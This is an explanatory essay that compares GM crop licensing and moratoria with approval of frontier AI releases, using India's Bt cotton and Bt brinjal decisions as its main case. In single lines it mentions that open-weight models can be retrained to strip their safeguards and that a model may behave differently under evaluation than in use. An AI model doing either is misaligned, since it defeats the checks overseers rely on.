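# Lessons from GM crop approvals and moratoria for licensing frontier AI releases

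## Why compare genetically modified crops with frontier AI?

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose genes scientists have altered by inserting genetic material in the laboratory. Farmers have grown them commercially since the mid-1990s, mostly in the Americas. Plantae's *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops* gives 75.4 million hectares in the United States and 67.9 million in Brazil for 2024. In most countries a public authority must approve a new GM crop before farmers may plant it, with very uneven results. India approved GM cotton in 2002 but halted a GM brinjal (aubergine) in 2010, after its regulator had approved it. The European Union has required authorisation since the 1990s, but its governments have almost never agreed on an authorisation. In 2026 the United States began, in practice, to review the most capable AI models before their release. This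 raises many of the questions that GM regulators have faced for three decades.

### Seeds and weights

To make a GM crop, scientists choose a gene for a useful trait, often from another species, and join it to DNA that switches the gene on inside a plant. They get this package into plant cells either with *Agrobacterium*, a soil microbe that naturally passes some of its DNA to plants, or by firing tiny metal particles coated with the DNA into them. The new DNA lands at a largely unpredictable spot, which affects how strongly the gene works and may disturb a nearby gene. So developers grow whole plants from many altered cells, discard most, and keep a line in which the trait works and the plant otherwise grows normally.

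An *event* is a single insertion of genetic material at a particular place in a plant's DNA. Regulators approve events, and breeders then cross an event into many local varieties by ordinary pollination, so the same event can reach farmers under dozens of brand names.

A Bt crop carries a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that lets it make an insect-killing protein. When a caterpillar eats the plant, the protein dissolves in its gut, binds to the gut wall and opens holes in it, and the caterpillar stops feeding and dies. The protein works only on some groups of insects, so a farmer can spray less against caterpillars but still has to deal with sap-sucking pests. The long-standing worries about such crops are harm to other insects or to people who eat them, the spread of the gene to related plants, and pests that evolve resistance.

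A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Its developer trains it by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on large amounts of text and other data. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. In a closed release, the developer keeps the weights and customers send requests to its computers, so the developer can watch for misuse, change the model or cut off a customer. In an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights. Most of these releases are less open than the name suggests, as *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) points out, because the companies behind them seldom give details of the training data or the evaluations. A developer cannot take back weights that people have downloaded, and *A Framework for the Private Governance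 of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the developer often cannot monitor how people use them either.

### Approval and its alternatives

Under a rule of approval before release, nobody may sell or release a product until a public authority has judged evidence about it. The authority's permission, with or without conditions, is a licence. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this kind of rule "approval regulation" and stress that the product must go through a minimum of testing and that the licence depends at least partly on the results. (The FDA is the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines.) People often confuse approval with lighter or heavier rules. These differ most clearly in what happens if the authority does nothing.

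| Rule | What the developer must do before release | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Submit evidence and wait for a decision | The product stays off the market |
| Registration | Tell the authority that the product exists | The product goes on sale |
| Disclosure | Publish or report set information, such as test results | The product goes on sale |
| Liability | Nothing, though a court may make it pay for harm later | The product goes on sale |
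| Ban | Nothing would be enough | The product stays off the market |

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to share safety test results with the US government, but they did not need its approval to release a model.

Laws often mix these forms. *Regulating High-Risk Technologies* (Yusoff, 2025) explains that Australia's Gene Technology Act 2000 prohibits any work with a GM organism unless it falls into one of four streams: licensed, notifiable low-risk, exempt or emergency. Deliberate release into the environment needs a licence. The regulator never considers the organism's economic benefit, so a large benefit cannot outweigh a small hazard.

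### Three kinds of moratorium

A moratorium is a halt to approvals or releases. Governments can declare one by law or order, as India's environment minister did for Bt brinjal. The public then knows what has stopped, who stopped it and who could start it again.

A halt can also happen because nobody makes a decision. Europe stopped approving new GM crops for several years from the late 1990s, although no law suspended approvals, because too few national governments would vote for them. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) describes a more technical halt that affected gene-edited plants. EU rules required developers to supply a laboratory method for identifying the genetic change, but for many gene edits no such method exists, because a laboratory cannot tell the edit from a natural mutation. Developers could apply for approval of these plants but could not get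 it until the European Parliament adopted new rules on 17 June 2026 that exempt many of them from the requirement. A halt like this has no end date, and no official has to defend it. It can happen only where products need approval, because under the lighter rules a product stays on sale while the authority is undecided.

The third kind is a pause that a company chooses itself. In 2004 Monsanto, then the leading GM seed company, shelved its weedkiller-tolerant wheat after farmers and foreign buyers objected, without an order from any regulator. Such a pause binds nobody else, and the company can end it whenever it likes.

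In the summer of 1974 an international group of researchers published a letter asking colleagues to suspend some gene-splicing work. Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974, genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* (2023) compares this episode with the AI pause letter of 2023. The geneticists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and replaced their pause with containment rules graded by risk. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) credits those rules with allowing decades of research without a documented public health incident. Critics say Asilomar left the decision to experts and excluded the public. The AI letter asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but the leading developers carried on. The 1974 pause was easier to achieve because it covered a small research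 community that was funded largely by public grants and had no product to sell.

### What the two products share

Governments face the same four problems with GM crops and frontier models: uncertain harm, illegal spread, public mistrust and influence over the regulator. These problems arise from four imperfect similarities between the products.

GM crops and open-weight AI models can both be copied after release. A farmer who buys GM seed can often save part of the harvest, replant it, sell it to neighbours or cross it with another variety. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can duplicate it in minutes at almost no cost, and can train it further to remove its safeguards. The comparison is weak for closed models unless their weights are stolen, because customers receive only the model's answers. In *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an internet forum for people who run open models,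 some users speculated that companies publish weights partly to head off legislation, since "enforcement becomes pointless" afterwards. India has had a similar enforcement problem with HTBt cotton, which kills insects and survives weedkiller. Farmers grow it widely, although the regulator has never approved it.

GM crops and frontier AI models both come mainly from a few firms. Three companies held about half of the GM seed market in the late 1990s, and commercial GM crops still come mainly from multinationals, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *50 years after Asilomar set a fractured framework* (2025). Having few developers is partly convenient for an AI regulator, which has fewer companies to watch, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* uses this point to argue for concentrating on the frontier. But the causes of concentration differ. Training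 a frontier model takes vast computing power whatever the law requires, whereas critics of GM regulation blame the cost of approval for keeping smaller developers out. Large firms may therefore have reason to welcome a licensing rule that burdens them.

Experts dispute the risks of both GM crops and frontier AI, and nobody can yet specify some of those risks. Economists call it Knightian uncertainty when no one can put a probability on a harm, and Carpenter and Ezell give it as one reason why simply copying medicine approval would suit AI badly. Such uncertainty is the usual ground for the precautionary principle, which holds that serious possible harm can justify restrictions before anyone has proved it. Verfassungsblog cites decades of health and environmental assessments of conventional genetic modification that identified no new hazards. AI regulators will find it harder to build such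 a record. A crop's genetic modification stays much the same from one season to the next, while a model's behaviour changes with its instructions, tools and further training, and a successor may replace it within months.

Finally, regulators of both technologies depend on the developer's data. The company that wants a GM crop approved runs or pays for most of the safety studies. The dependence can be greater in AI. *If open source is to win, it must go public* notes that outsiders often cannot confirm which version of a model they are testing, or whether it behaves the same way under evaluation as in ordinary use. A critic who distrusts the developer therefore has little reason to trust the regulator's decision.

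### Who has drawn the comparison

Much of the early interest came from scientists who feared a repeat of the European backlash against GM crops. *Why a Top Scientist Thinks AI Could Face a Massive Public Backlash* (Laursen, 2018) reported such a warning from the British physicist Jim Al-Khalili. Angela McLean, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, later made a similar point to a parliamentary committee, according to VOI's *British Government*. *Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance* is an early direct comparison. Its abstract describes, in terms that would fit either GM crops or AI, a technology that most scientists consider safe, although some commentators warn that careless or malicious uses could cause planet-wide catastrophes.

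*Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) compares the European campaigns against GM crops in the 1990s with campaigns against nuclear weapons, geoengineering and other technologies. Harrison estimates that protest raised the probability of Europe's de facto moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points, and concludes that activists can defeat a rich industry. Harrison also argues that AI protesters have public worry on their side but lack the allies inside governments that the GM campaigners had, so a near-term pause looks difficult. The percentages are Harrison's own judgement. Harrison studied the GM campaigns at length but spent only a few hours on each case in the wider comparison, and discloses having joined AI protests.

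In *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024), Susan Dudley of George Washington University examines commercial flight, biotechnology and the internet to ask whether AI needs a new framework or whether existing principles and authorities can deal with some of its risks. The United States took the second approach to biotechnology in 1986, when it divided oversight of GM products among existing agencies under existing laws. Dudley calls her lessons preliminary. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) covers the same three technologies but draws a more confident lesson from biotechnology, arguing that the industry flourished because early rules were targeted rather than blanket. RAND's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* considers genetic engineering alongside nuclear technology, the internet and encryption, and highlights the difference between governing physical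 and nonphysical assets.

Yusoff considers Australia's gene technology law, which has been in use for more than two decades, a better model for AI in health care than the EU's AI Act. This is because an independent regulator assesses the risk under the Australian law, while the AI Act leaves much of that work to the companies. An article in the libertarian magazine Reason presents the opposition to genetic engineering as purely harmful, arguing that it slowed innovations that could have helped with food security and climate change.

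These writers disagree partly about values, but they also use different evidence. Harrison looks at Europe in the 1990s, and Yusoff looks at an Australian statute. The lesson drawn from GM crops depends heavily on the country and decade studied.

### Medicines, pathogens and the choice of precedent

Most proposals to license AI start from medicines; Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* is typical. Others start from dangerous pathogens. IAPS's *Catching Bugs* examines the US programme that controls laboratories holding them, and finds in it a precedent for licensing during development and a warning against rules that work as checklists. GM crops reproduce, which medicines do not, and they have a mass market of customers who want to pass them on, which pathogen laboratories lack. The Sentience Institute also found that public support for medical biotechnology has consistently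 exceeded support for food biotechnology. Crops therefore show what happens when a product spreads through its users, when the people asked to accept the risk see little benefit for themselves, and when ministers overrule or ignore a favourable scientific opinion. Medicines are the better guide to measuring benefit and harm in controlled trials on people.

Any single precedent can mislead. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) warns of an "analogy trap", in which lawmakers fit AI into an existing category and end up with contradictory policy. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, notes that people remember the dangerous technologies governments failed to stop and forget those nobody built, so history looks less favourable to restraint than it was. Maas does not think the past supplies a blueprint.

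A comparison can be useful even where the two cases differ. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found that many uses of the analogy do not depend on close similarity. For example, it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would probably not work for AI, and why. The same is true of GM crops, and India is easier to learn from than most countries because one committee there cleared two Bt crops within eight years, a cotton and a brinjal, and only the cotton went on sale.

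## How did India approve Bt cotton, and how did the crop perform?

Indian seed companies wanted Bt cotton because of bollworms, caterpillars that bore into the pods that hold the cotton fibre. By the late 1990s the worst of them, the American bollworm, had become resistant to most of the recommended insecticides. Farmers sprayed as many as 10 to 16 times a season, according to *Bt Cotton in India* (Karihaloo and Kumar, 2009), a status report for a regional body that supports agricultural biotechnology. Breeders had found no resistance to bollworms in cotton or its near relatives, so they could not produce a resistant variety by ordinary crossing.

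### From imported seed to approval

India's environment ministry issued its rules on GM organisms in 1989, under the Environment (Protection) Act of 1986. The rules divide oversight among several committees. A biosafety committee inside the company or institute approves low-risk laboratory work. The Review Committee on Genetic Manipulation, part of the Department of Biotechnology, decides on riskier experiments and small field trials, and a monitoring committee under it visits the plots. Small trials are limited to one acre per site and 20 acres in total per season, according to Karihaloo and Kumar. Larger trials and commercial release need approval from the environment ministry's Genetic Engineering Approval Committee (GEAC). State committees can inspect fields and punish violations, and district committees monitor safety.

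In March 1995 the Department of Biotechnology allowed Mahyco, a leading Indian seed company, to import 100 grams of cotton seed from Monsanto, according to Frontline's *Green signal for Bt-cotton* (2002). The seed was an American variety carrying the event MON 531, which makes the Bt protein Cry1Ac. Mahyco crossed the event into 40 Indian parent lines and tested the resulting plants in greenhouses and at one field site until 1998. It then ran trials at 40 sites in nine states, and a year later at 10 sites in six states. In July 2000 GEAC allowed larger trials on 85 hectares.

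Mahyco applied for commercial release in June 2001. The Genetic Engineering Approval Committee (GEAC) told it to repeat its field trials, because the earlier ones had not properly measured the crop's potential, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Genetic Engineering Approval Committee Meets on Bt. Cotton* (2001). The Indian Council of Agricultural Research, a public body, tested the same hybrids at 11 of its centres. That autumn, officials found that another firm had been selling unapproved Bt cotton in Gujarat. In Frontline's view, this made GEAC's consent inevitable. GEAC approved three Mahyco hybrids on 26 March 2002.

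### What the tests covered

Public institutes carried out the safety studies for Mahyco, using protocols the Review Committee had approved. Researchers found that Bt cotton pollen fertilised other cotton only within two metres. They also found that Bt seeds germinated no more vigorously than ordinary ones, which suggested that the plant would not become a weed. The Bt protein in dead plant tissue lost half its strength in soil in about 41 days. Cows, buffaloes, poultry and fish ate Bt cottonseed meal without harm, goats showed no toxic effects, and rats showed no new allergic reactions. Refined cottonseed oil, the part that people eat, contained no Bt protein.

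Cotton was an easy first case, since people eat little of it and its pollen is heavy and sticky. There was much less evidence on how pests would adapt. Scientists collected American bollworms from nine states and measured the dose of Cry1Ac that killed half of them. The dose varied about fivefold between places, and the regulator could use these figures as a baseline for detecting resistance later. Karihaloo and Kumar describe no such baseline for the pink bollworm, a smaller caterpillar that attacks late in the season, although Frontline reported in April 2002 that Cry1Ac had only a moderate effect on it.

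The monitoring committee said it could not predict how many generations American bollworm would take to develop resistance in the field. In a laboratory at the Central Institute for Cotton Research, insects had become resistant after eight to ten generations. Field trials could not settle the question because the pressure on insects to adapt depends on how much of a region's cotton is Bt, and the 2001 trials covered about 100 hectares in a country with millions of hectares of cotton.

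### A three-year approval with 15 conditions

The approval covered central and southern India, lasted three years and carried 15 conditions. The ministry could revoke it. Mahyco had to monitor bollworms' susceptibility to the Bt toxin at its own expense, study the effects on other insects, educate farmers, and have its dealers record who bought seed and where the buyers would sow it.

The most important condition was the refuge, a strip of ordinary cotton around each Bt field. A few insects in any bollworm population may carry genes that let them survive the Bt protein. If all the cotton is Bt, the survivors are mainly these insects, and they breed with each other. Ordinary cotton nearby keeps many susceptible moths alive, so a resistant moth will probably mate with a susceptible one. Their offspring still die on Bt plants if resistance is recessive, meaning that an insect needs two copies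 of the gene to survive.

Nobody had modelled how large a refuge Indian conditions required, so GEAC took its figure from American practice. The draft condition required five rows of ordinary cotton or 20% of the field, whichever was larger, and Mahyco had to sell the ordinary seed along with the Bt seed. This was a large sacrifice on a one-acre farm, and some GEAC members wanted to change the rule to whichever was smaller. The monitoring committee had suggested that the government designate large continuous areas for Bt cotton and plan the refuges there, so that no smallholder would have to give up a fifth of a field. GEAC did not adopt the idea, and its chairman expected farmers to see the need for refuges and cooperate.

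P. K. Ghosh, an adviser to the Department of Biotechnology who sat on GEAC, told Frontline that other crops nearby would serve as refuges even if farmers planted no refuges themselves. This was reasonable for the American bollworm, which feeds on many crops, but not for the pink bollworm, which feeds mainly on cotton, as *Managing Practical Resistance of Lepidopteran Pests to Bt Cotton in China* explains. Frontline called all the conditions unenforceable and suspected that they were really meant to ward off criticism.

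### Adoption and yields

Farmers took up the crop quickly. Legal Bt cotton covered 30,000 hectares in 2002, 100,000 in 2003 and 500,000 in 2004, according to ISAAA, an organisation that promotes GM crops. Its share of India's cotton area reached 93% by 2012 and was 94% in 2019. National yields rose and then fell back.

| Season | Share of cotton area under Bt | Average yield of cotton fibre |
|---|---|---|
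| 2002–03 | Under 1% | 302 kg per hectare |
| 2007–08 | Over 80% | 567 kg per hectare |
| 2017–18 | Over 90% | 505 kg per hectare |
| 2025–26 | No figure published | About 430 kg per hectare |

The first two yields come from Karihaloo and Kumar and the third from *Evidence for population expansion of Cotton pink bollworm Pectinophora gossypiella*. The last is the provisional harvest of 4.95 million tonnes divided by the area of about 11.5 million hectares, both from the Press Information Bureau's *White Gold* (2026). In 2007–08 India harvested 5.4 million tonnes from 9.4 million hectares.

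Matin Qaim and David Zilberman published the first prominent estimate of the Bt gene's effect in Science in 2003. They used trials from the 2001 season on 157 farms in three states. Scientific American reported that each farm grew the Bt hybrid next to the same hybrid without the gene and a popular local hybrid. Comparing the same hybrid with and without the gene separates the effect of the gene from that of the variety. The Bt plots yielded 80% more than the same hybrid without the gene, and farmers sprayed them against bollworms 0.6 times on average instead of 3.7.

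The 80% gain was a poor guide to ordinary seasons because insects destroyed an unusually large share of the crop on the conventional plots in 2001, about 60%. Critics also objected that the sites did not represent the whole cotton belt. Later studies of commercial fields, which Karihaloo and Kumar summarise, mostly found smaller gains, and the results varied widely. Data from 9,000 farmers' plots in Maharashtra showed yield advantages of 45% in 2002 and 63% in 2003. The Deccan Development Society, a campaigning group, followed 440 farmers in Andhra Pradesh for three years and reported that Bt cotton yielded nearly 30% less than ordinary cotton on small farms without irrigation.

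### Why the studies disagree

*Adopting Hybrid Bt Cotton* (Plewis, 2019) describes two biases that can inflate the results of farm surveys. The first farmers to buy a new, expensive seed may be richer or more skilled, and would have had better harvests anyway (selection bias). A farmer who grows both Bt and non-Bt cotton may also give the more expensive Bt plants more care (cultivation bias).

Jonas Kathage and Qaim tried to remove the first bias in *Economic Impacts and Impact Dynamics of Bt (Bacillus thuringiensis) Cotton in India* (2012). They surveyed 533 farm households in four states every two years from 2002 to 2008. Following the same farms helped them control for differences between farmers who chose Bt cotton and those who did not, because a farmer's skill and soil change little between surveys. They estimated that Bt cotton raised yields by 24% and profits by 50%, and household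 consumption by 18% in 2006–2008. They saw no sign that the benefits were fading, but the survey did not cover northern India and ended in 2008, the year scientists collected the first resistant pink bollworms.

In 2020, K. R. Kranthi, a former director of the Central Institute for Cotton Research, and the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone published a comparison of Bt cotton adoption, yields, and fertiliser and insecticide use over 20 years, nationally and by state. Stone summarises the main finding in *A Long-term Analysis of a Controversial GMO Crop*. Yields jumped in 2003–04, but most farmers switched to Bt seed only in 2005–2007, when yields rose just slightly. The jump coincided with heavier use of fertiliser and, to a lesser extent, with new insecticides. Insecticide spending fell after farmers adopted Bt cotton, but only briefly. Stone also thinks that activists who call the crop a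 disaster overstate their case.

The timing is strong evidence. ISAAA's own figure for 2003 is little more than 1% of India's cotton land. Farmers also planted illegal Bt seed, but it would have had to cover many times the legal area to move the national average much.

The two results also conflict less than they seem to. If Bt cotton yields 24% more and covers 80% of the land, it raises the national average by about 19%. The average actually rose 88% between 2002–03 and 2007–08, from a low starting point in a drought year. By Kathage and Qaim's estimate, most of the increase therefore came from other causes. Critics name several, including a switch away from traditional Asian cotton species, which occupied 28% of the area in 2000, according to *Yield and Economic Performance of Organic and Conventional Cotton-Based Farming Systems*.

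Fertiliser is the hardest of these causes to deal with. Plewis points out that holding fertiliser constant may underestimate the effect of Bt cotton, because some farmers may have bought fertiliser with the money they saved on insecticide. This could explain some of the later growth in fertiliser use, but not an increase that came before the seed. Comparisons between neighbouring plots may also miss a benefit, because Bt cotton may have reduced bollworm numbers for everyone in the area. Karihaloo and Kumar give survey figures in which insecticide use on conventional plots fell from 10.3 kg per hectare in 2002–03 to 3.8 kg in 2006–07.

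Qaim replied to Kranthi and Stone's review in the same journal. ISAAA's *Bt Cotton Adoption in India Impacts Yields, Profits, and Living Standards* (2020) reports that he welcomed a long-term analysis, because the effects can change as pests evolve, but maintained that small farms had gained substantially. Mayee, Choudhary and Suresh, of the South Asia Biotechnology Centre in New Delhi, called the review's conclusions biased and warned that they could derail the technology.

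Plewis's own study covered three northern states that the farm surveys had left out. Insecticide costs fell in all three after Bt cotton arrived, but yields rose only in Rajasthan. Subramanian (2023), in *Sustainable agriculture and GM crops*, studied the second decade, using a random sample of 320 households in one district of Karnataka between 2012 and 2017. Yields stagnated and Bt cotton had no significant effect on profits. By then no farmer in the sample grew ordinary cotton, so Subramanian could compare Bt cotton only with other uses of the land. Overall, the evidence supports a real gain from Bt cotton in the first decade, though smaller than its promoters claimed, and a much smaller one afterwards.

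Some campaigners, most prominently Vandana Shiva, have argued that Bt crops failed, left farmers in debt and drove many to suicide. *Farmer-suicide in India* sets out their case, which rests on reports of crop failure and on surveys in which organic farmers earned more. Plewis studied the suicide statistics and finds no evidence linking Bt cotton to a rise in the suicide rate. Stone notes that debt and suicide were already notorious in the cotton belt in the late 1990s, before GEAC approved any Bt seed.

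### How the pink bollworm became resistant

Scientists found the first resistant pink bollworms in a sample taken in Gujarat in 2008, six years after the approval. It took 42 to 47 times the normal dose of Cry1Ac to kill them. According to *Increased Frequency of Pink Bollworm Resistance to Bt Toxin Cry1Ac in China*, the authorities made no major change to resistance management. In 2009, unusually large numbers of the insect appeared on Bt cotton in four districts of Gujarat, and by 2010 resistance had reached Maharashtra and Madhya Pradesh.

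Monsanto's second version, Bollgard II, had been on sale since 2006. It makes a second Bt protein, Cry2Ab, so that an insect resistant to one protein should die from the other. This works best while insects are susceptible to both. Where the pink bollworm already tolerated Cry1Ac, only the second protein protected the crop. By 2015 the insect was widely resistant to Bollgard II too. In Subramanian's district, the average yield fell from 976 kg of harvested cotton per acre in 2013–14 to 380 kg in 2015–16, when the infestation was so bad that farmers gave up spraying.

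*Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm* links this rapid resistance to farmers' failure to plant refuges. The paper gives no compliance rate, but if 94% of India's cotton was Bt in 2019, refuges covered at most 6%, less than a third of the required 20%. The gap would be smaller if the statistics count refuge strips as part of the Bt area. Farmers had little reason to plant refuges, because they lost part of the harvest to bollworms that season, while the benefit came years later and went to everyone in the district.

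American growers, who faced the same insect, kept 25% of their cotton as a refuge each year from 1996 to 2005. From 2006 they worked with government scientists to release large numbers of sterile moths. The US Department of Agriculture declared the pest eradicated from the country's cotton in 2018.

The American bollworm, Bt cotton's original target, has remained largely under control in India, but farmers have had to spray against sap-sucking insects, which multiplied as fertiliser use rose. Kranthi and Stone's figures show farmers spending more on insecticide than before Bt cotton, and Washington University's *Long-term analysis shows GM cotton no match for insects in India* (2020) quotes Stone saying the situation was getting worse. In 2025 the economist Ambika Subash surveyed more than 80 farm households in Madhya Pradesh for Down To Earth's *Silent spread*. About 90% said they had looked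 for new seed because pink bollworm and other pests kept attacking Bollgard II, and some reported spraying up to 15 times a season, as often as farmers did before 2002. Nearly half had tried illegal HTBt cotton.

### What the regulator did after approval

In December 2002, with the first harvest still coming in, the environment minister told parliament that Bt cotton was performing satisfactorily, on the word of committees that the ministry had sent to each state. Two months later members of parliament asked about a newspaper report that a panel's findings had been "fudged". The government's reply, in Lok Sabha's *Scientific Assessment of Bt. Cotton* (2003), called the committees' work objective and did not address the allegation. (The Lok Sabha is the lower house.)

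The three-year limit on the approval led GEAC to review the hybrids in 2005, using reports that Mahyco and the state governments had prepared separately, according to Greenpeace (2005). State governments and farmers' groups had also sent GEAC their views on how the crop was performing. According to a minister's answer in the Parliament of India, GEAC renewed one hybrid for central India only, and the other two for central and southern India, excluding Andhra Pradesh. Pest resistance to the crop had not yet been observed in 2005, and nobody had a poor harvest to blame on it.

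GEAC gave new hybrids with the same gene less scrutiny. Before the 2005 review, it had already decided that the company Rasi needed no further biosafety assessment for such hybrids, according to the Press Information Bureau's *GEAC Gives Its Approval for Largescale Trial of RCH 2 Bt Cotton*. From April 2009, companies could get approval for new hybrids with any of four known events (specific gene insertions) by submitting affidavits to a standing committee. By August 2009, India had approved 619 Bt hybrids and varieties. This was sensible for food safety, since the event was the same each time. But pests' resistance to Bt depends on the total area under Bt cotton, which nobody considers when approving a new hybrid.

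Mahyco was mainly responsible for enforcing the refuge rule, which meant persuading its customers to sow less of its main product. State and district committees had the legal power to inspect, but Frontline judged in 2002 that neither the central government nor the states had enough staff to check every field. The conditions also did not commit GEAC to any particular step if it found resistant insects or if farmers planted no refuges. So GEAC did not have to make a decision when scientists reported resistance in Gujarat, whereas it had needed to make one in 2005, when the first approvals expired.

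The ministry could still have revoked the approval, but this became harder every year. During the first three seasons Bt cotton covered less than a tenth of the land, and farmers could easily have gone back to ordinary seed. Organiser's *Bharatiya Kisan Sangh demands centre to de-notify BT Cotton* reports that in June 2026 the Bharatiya Kisan Sangh, a large farmers' union, asked the government to withdraw both versions of Bollgard because output was falling. Withdrawal would by then have affected nearly every cotton farmer in the country. A month later the government still credited Bt cotton with higher farm incomes, and was funding a programme to breed new pest-resistant varieties and raise output to about 8.5 million tonnes by 2031.

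## Why did India halt Bt brinjal after its regulator had approved it?

Brinjal was a harder case than cotton because many Indians eat it almost daily and farmers grow hundreds of local varieties. Its worst pest is the fruit and shoot borer, a caterpillar that, within hours of hatching, tunnels into the plant, where sprays cannot reach it. The Genetic Engineering Approval Committee's *Report of the Expert Committee (EC-II) on Bt Brinjal Event EE-1* (2009) puts the loss at 60–70% of the harvest even after repeated spraying. Some wild relatives resist the insect, but breeders could not cross that resistance into the crop.

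Mahyco, the company behind India's first Bt cotton, began work on a Bt brinjal in 2000. Its genetically modified line, EE-1, makes the same Cry1Ac protein as the cotton. Mahyco bred the trait into eight of its own hybrids and shared it with two public universities, which bred it into ten local varieties.

### Nine years of tests

From 2002 Mahyco studied how far the pollen travelled and whether the plant could become a weed, and it had laboratories feed the crop to rats, rabbits, goats, chickens, fish and cows. In April 2006 the Review Committee on Genetic Manipulation judged the crop safe and recommended large trials. Before deciding on the trials, GEAC appointed an expert committee under Deepak Pental, the vice-chancellor of Delhi University. In July 2007 the committee agreed that the data showed the crop to be safe, but it asked for more studies because this would be India's first GM food.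 In August GEAC allowed two seasons of large trials at 10 or 11 sites, under the director of the Indian Institute of Vegetable Research, a public body.

In 2005 Aruna Rodrigues, a development economist turned campaigner, had petitioned the Supreme Court to stop releases of GM organisms until India had transparent and independent testing. According to *Legal cases laid ground for Bt brinjal ban* (Venkatesan, 2010), the court froze new approvals for a time and had the ministry invite two outsiders to GEAC's meetings, the molecular biologist P. M. Bhargava and the agricultural scientist M. S. Swaminathan. After another court order, GEAC published Mahyco's full safety dossier. Two foreign critics, Gilles-Eric Séralini and Judy Carman, examined it and questioned the crop's safety. Bhargava told Down To Earth, in *BT Brinjal cannot be grown commercially till safety issues are sorted out* (2009),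 that their reports came before GEAC in January 2009. GEAC then set up a second expert committee.

GEAC had attached 12 conditions to the large trials, and it relaxed or dropped four of them. Researchers measured pollen flow at two sites instead of six, because six would have needed 552 acres. GEAC waived a test on goats and a skin test on guinea pigs, partly because guidelines adopted in 2008 no longer required them. Nobody tested the flavour, because the food laboratory GEAC had chosen declined to work on a GM product. A study of the economic benefits, which was a fifth condition, was still in progress when the second committee finished.

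The second committee met twice, in July and August 2009. Its members included the director who had supervised the large trials. It reported on 8 October that the benefits "far outweigh" the risks and that no further studies were necessary. It reasoned that longer animal tests were unjustified because tests of up to 90 days had shown no toxic effects. It rejected a list of extra tests that Bhargava wanted, and warned that imposing stricter requirements over hypothetical concerns would damage research, especially in public institutions.

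### GEAC approves, then asks the government

GEAC met on 14 October 2009, six days after receiving the report, and concluded that Bt brinjal was safe to release. PRS Legislative Research, which briefs Indian members of parliament, records one dissent, by Bhargava. According to GMWatch's *Bt brinjal clearance ignored dissenters*, he wrote to the ministry that two other members had also disagreed and that GEAC had not allowed enough time to study the 102-page report.

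GEAC had approved Bt cotton itself in 2002, but it sent its recommendation on Bt brinjal to the government for a "final view", noting in its minutes that the decision had important national policy implications. Within two days, the environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, published the second committee's report, invited comments until the end of December and promised to hold public meetings before deciding.

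### Seven public meetings

Ramesh held the meetings in seven cities between 13 January and 6 February 2010, and almost 8,000 people came. He chose Kolkata and Bhubaneswar because West Bengal and Orissa grow half of India's brinjal, and Ahmedabad and Nagpur because farmers there had years of experience with Bt cotton. He also wrote to the chief ministers of the main brinjal-growing states and asked scientists in India and abroad for their opinions.

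The meetings were a poor sample of opinion. At Ahmedabad, 18 of the 28 farmers who spoke rejected Bt brinjal, as did 13 of the 15 scientists, according to BioSpectrum's *Dark clouds gather over Bt brinjal* (2010). But the same trade magazine reported that most scientists in public laboratories had stayed away from the meetings for fear of being shouted down. The seed companies, including Mahyco, stayed away too. A Punjab farming group opposed to the crop objected that a single meeting in Chandigarh had to represent most of northern India, according to Scoop's *Make Bt Brinjal consultation more representative*.

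The meetings did bring out objections that GEAC's review had left aside, such as who would control the seed and whether shoppers could avoid the crop. In *The humble brinjal's Bt moment?*, Ramesh (2014) later complained of both the activists' intolerance and the scientists' "disdainful arrogance".

### The minister's reasons

Ramesh announced the moratorium on 9 February 2010, three days after the last meeting, and published his reasons at once. Outlook India's *A Moratorium On The Release Of Bt-Brinjal* reproduces his decision in full. The moratorium applied only to event EE-1, and he stressed that he was not judging genetic engineering in general.

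He cited the lack of scientific consensus as one reason. The Indian Council for Agricultural Research, the Department of Biotechnology and several eminent biologists supported release, while Séralini, Carman and other foreign scientists opposed it. Some critics made narrower claims than the campaigners. David Andow of the University of Minnesota questioned whether the environmental assessment was adequate, but said he could not conclude that it was wrong. The most influential advice came from inside the government, where the head of the Indian Council of Medical Research and the national drug controller both recommended independent tests of chronic toxicity, meaning harm from eating the crop over a long period.

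That advice fit poorly with the council's own 2008 guidelines, which the second committee had relied on when it ruled out further tests. But the Centre for Science and Environment's *How Bt brinjal was cleared* quotes GEAC minutes in which the council agreed with Bhargava about testing chronic toxicity.

Ramesh was partly wrong when he wrote that the developers had carried out the tests themselves and that no independent laboratory had done any. Public institutes had run the studies on fish, chickens and cows, and another public institute had supervised the large trials. However, private contract laboratories had done the toxicity tests on rats, rabbits and goats for Mahyco, and those tests mattered most to the dispute about human health.

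The state governments gave Ramesh political grounds for the moratorium. Agriculture is a state responsibility under India's constitution, and no state that replied supported release. Kerala asked for a national moratorium of at least 50 years, while West Bengal only wanted its own experts to examine the report. BioSpectrum pointed out that parties opposed to the central government ran six of the seven states that refused the crop. Ramesh's own Congress party ran the seventh, Andhra Pradesh, which described GEAC's data as insufficient in its letter.

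Ramesh also feared that Bt brinjal would contaminate or displace India's many local varieties; the national gene bank held 3,951 brinjal collections. The second committee had studied only contamination. It found that brinjal crossed with one wild relative to a limited extent, and only when researchers transferred the pollen by hand. Displacement was the more plausible danger, because Bt cotton had already replaced nearly all other cotton. Field trials could not have ruled it out, because it depends on which seed farmers choose to buy.

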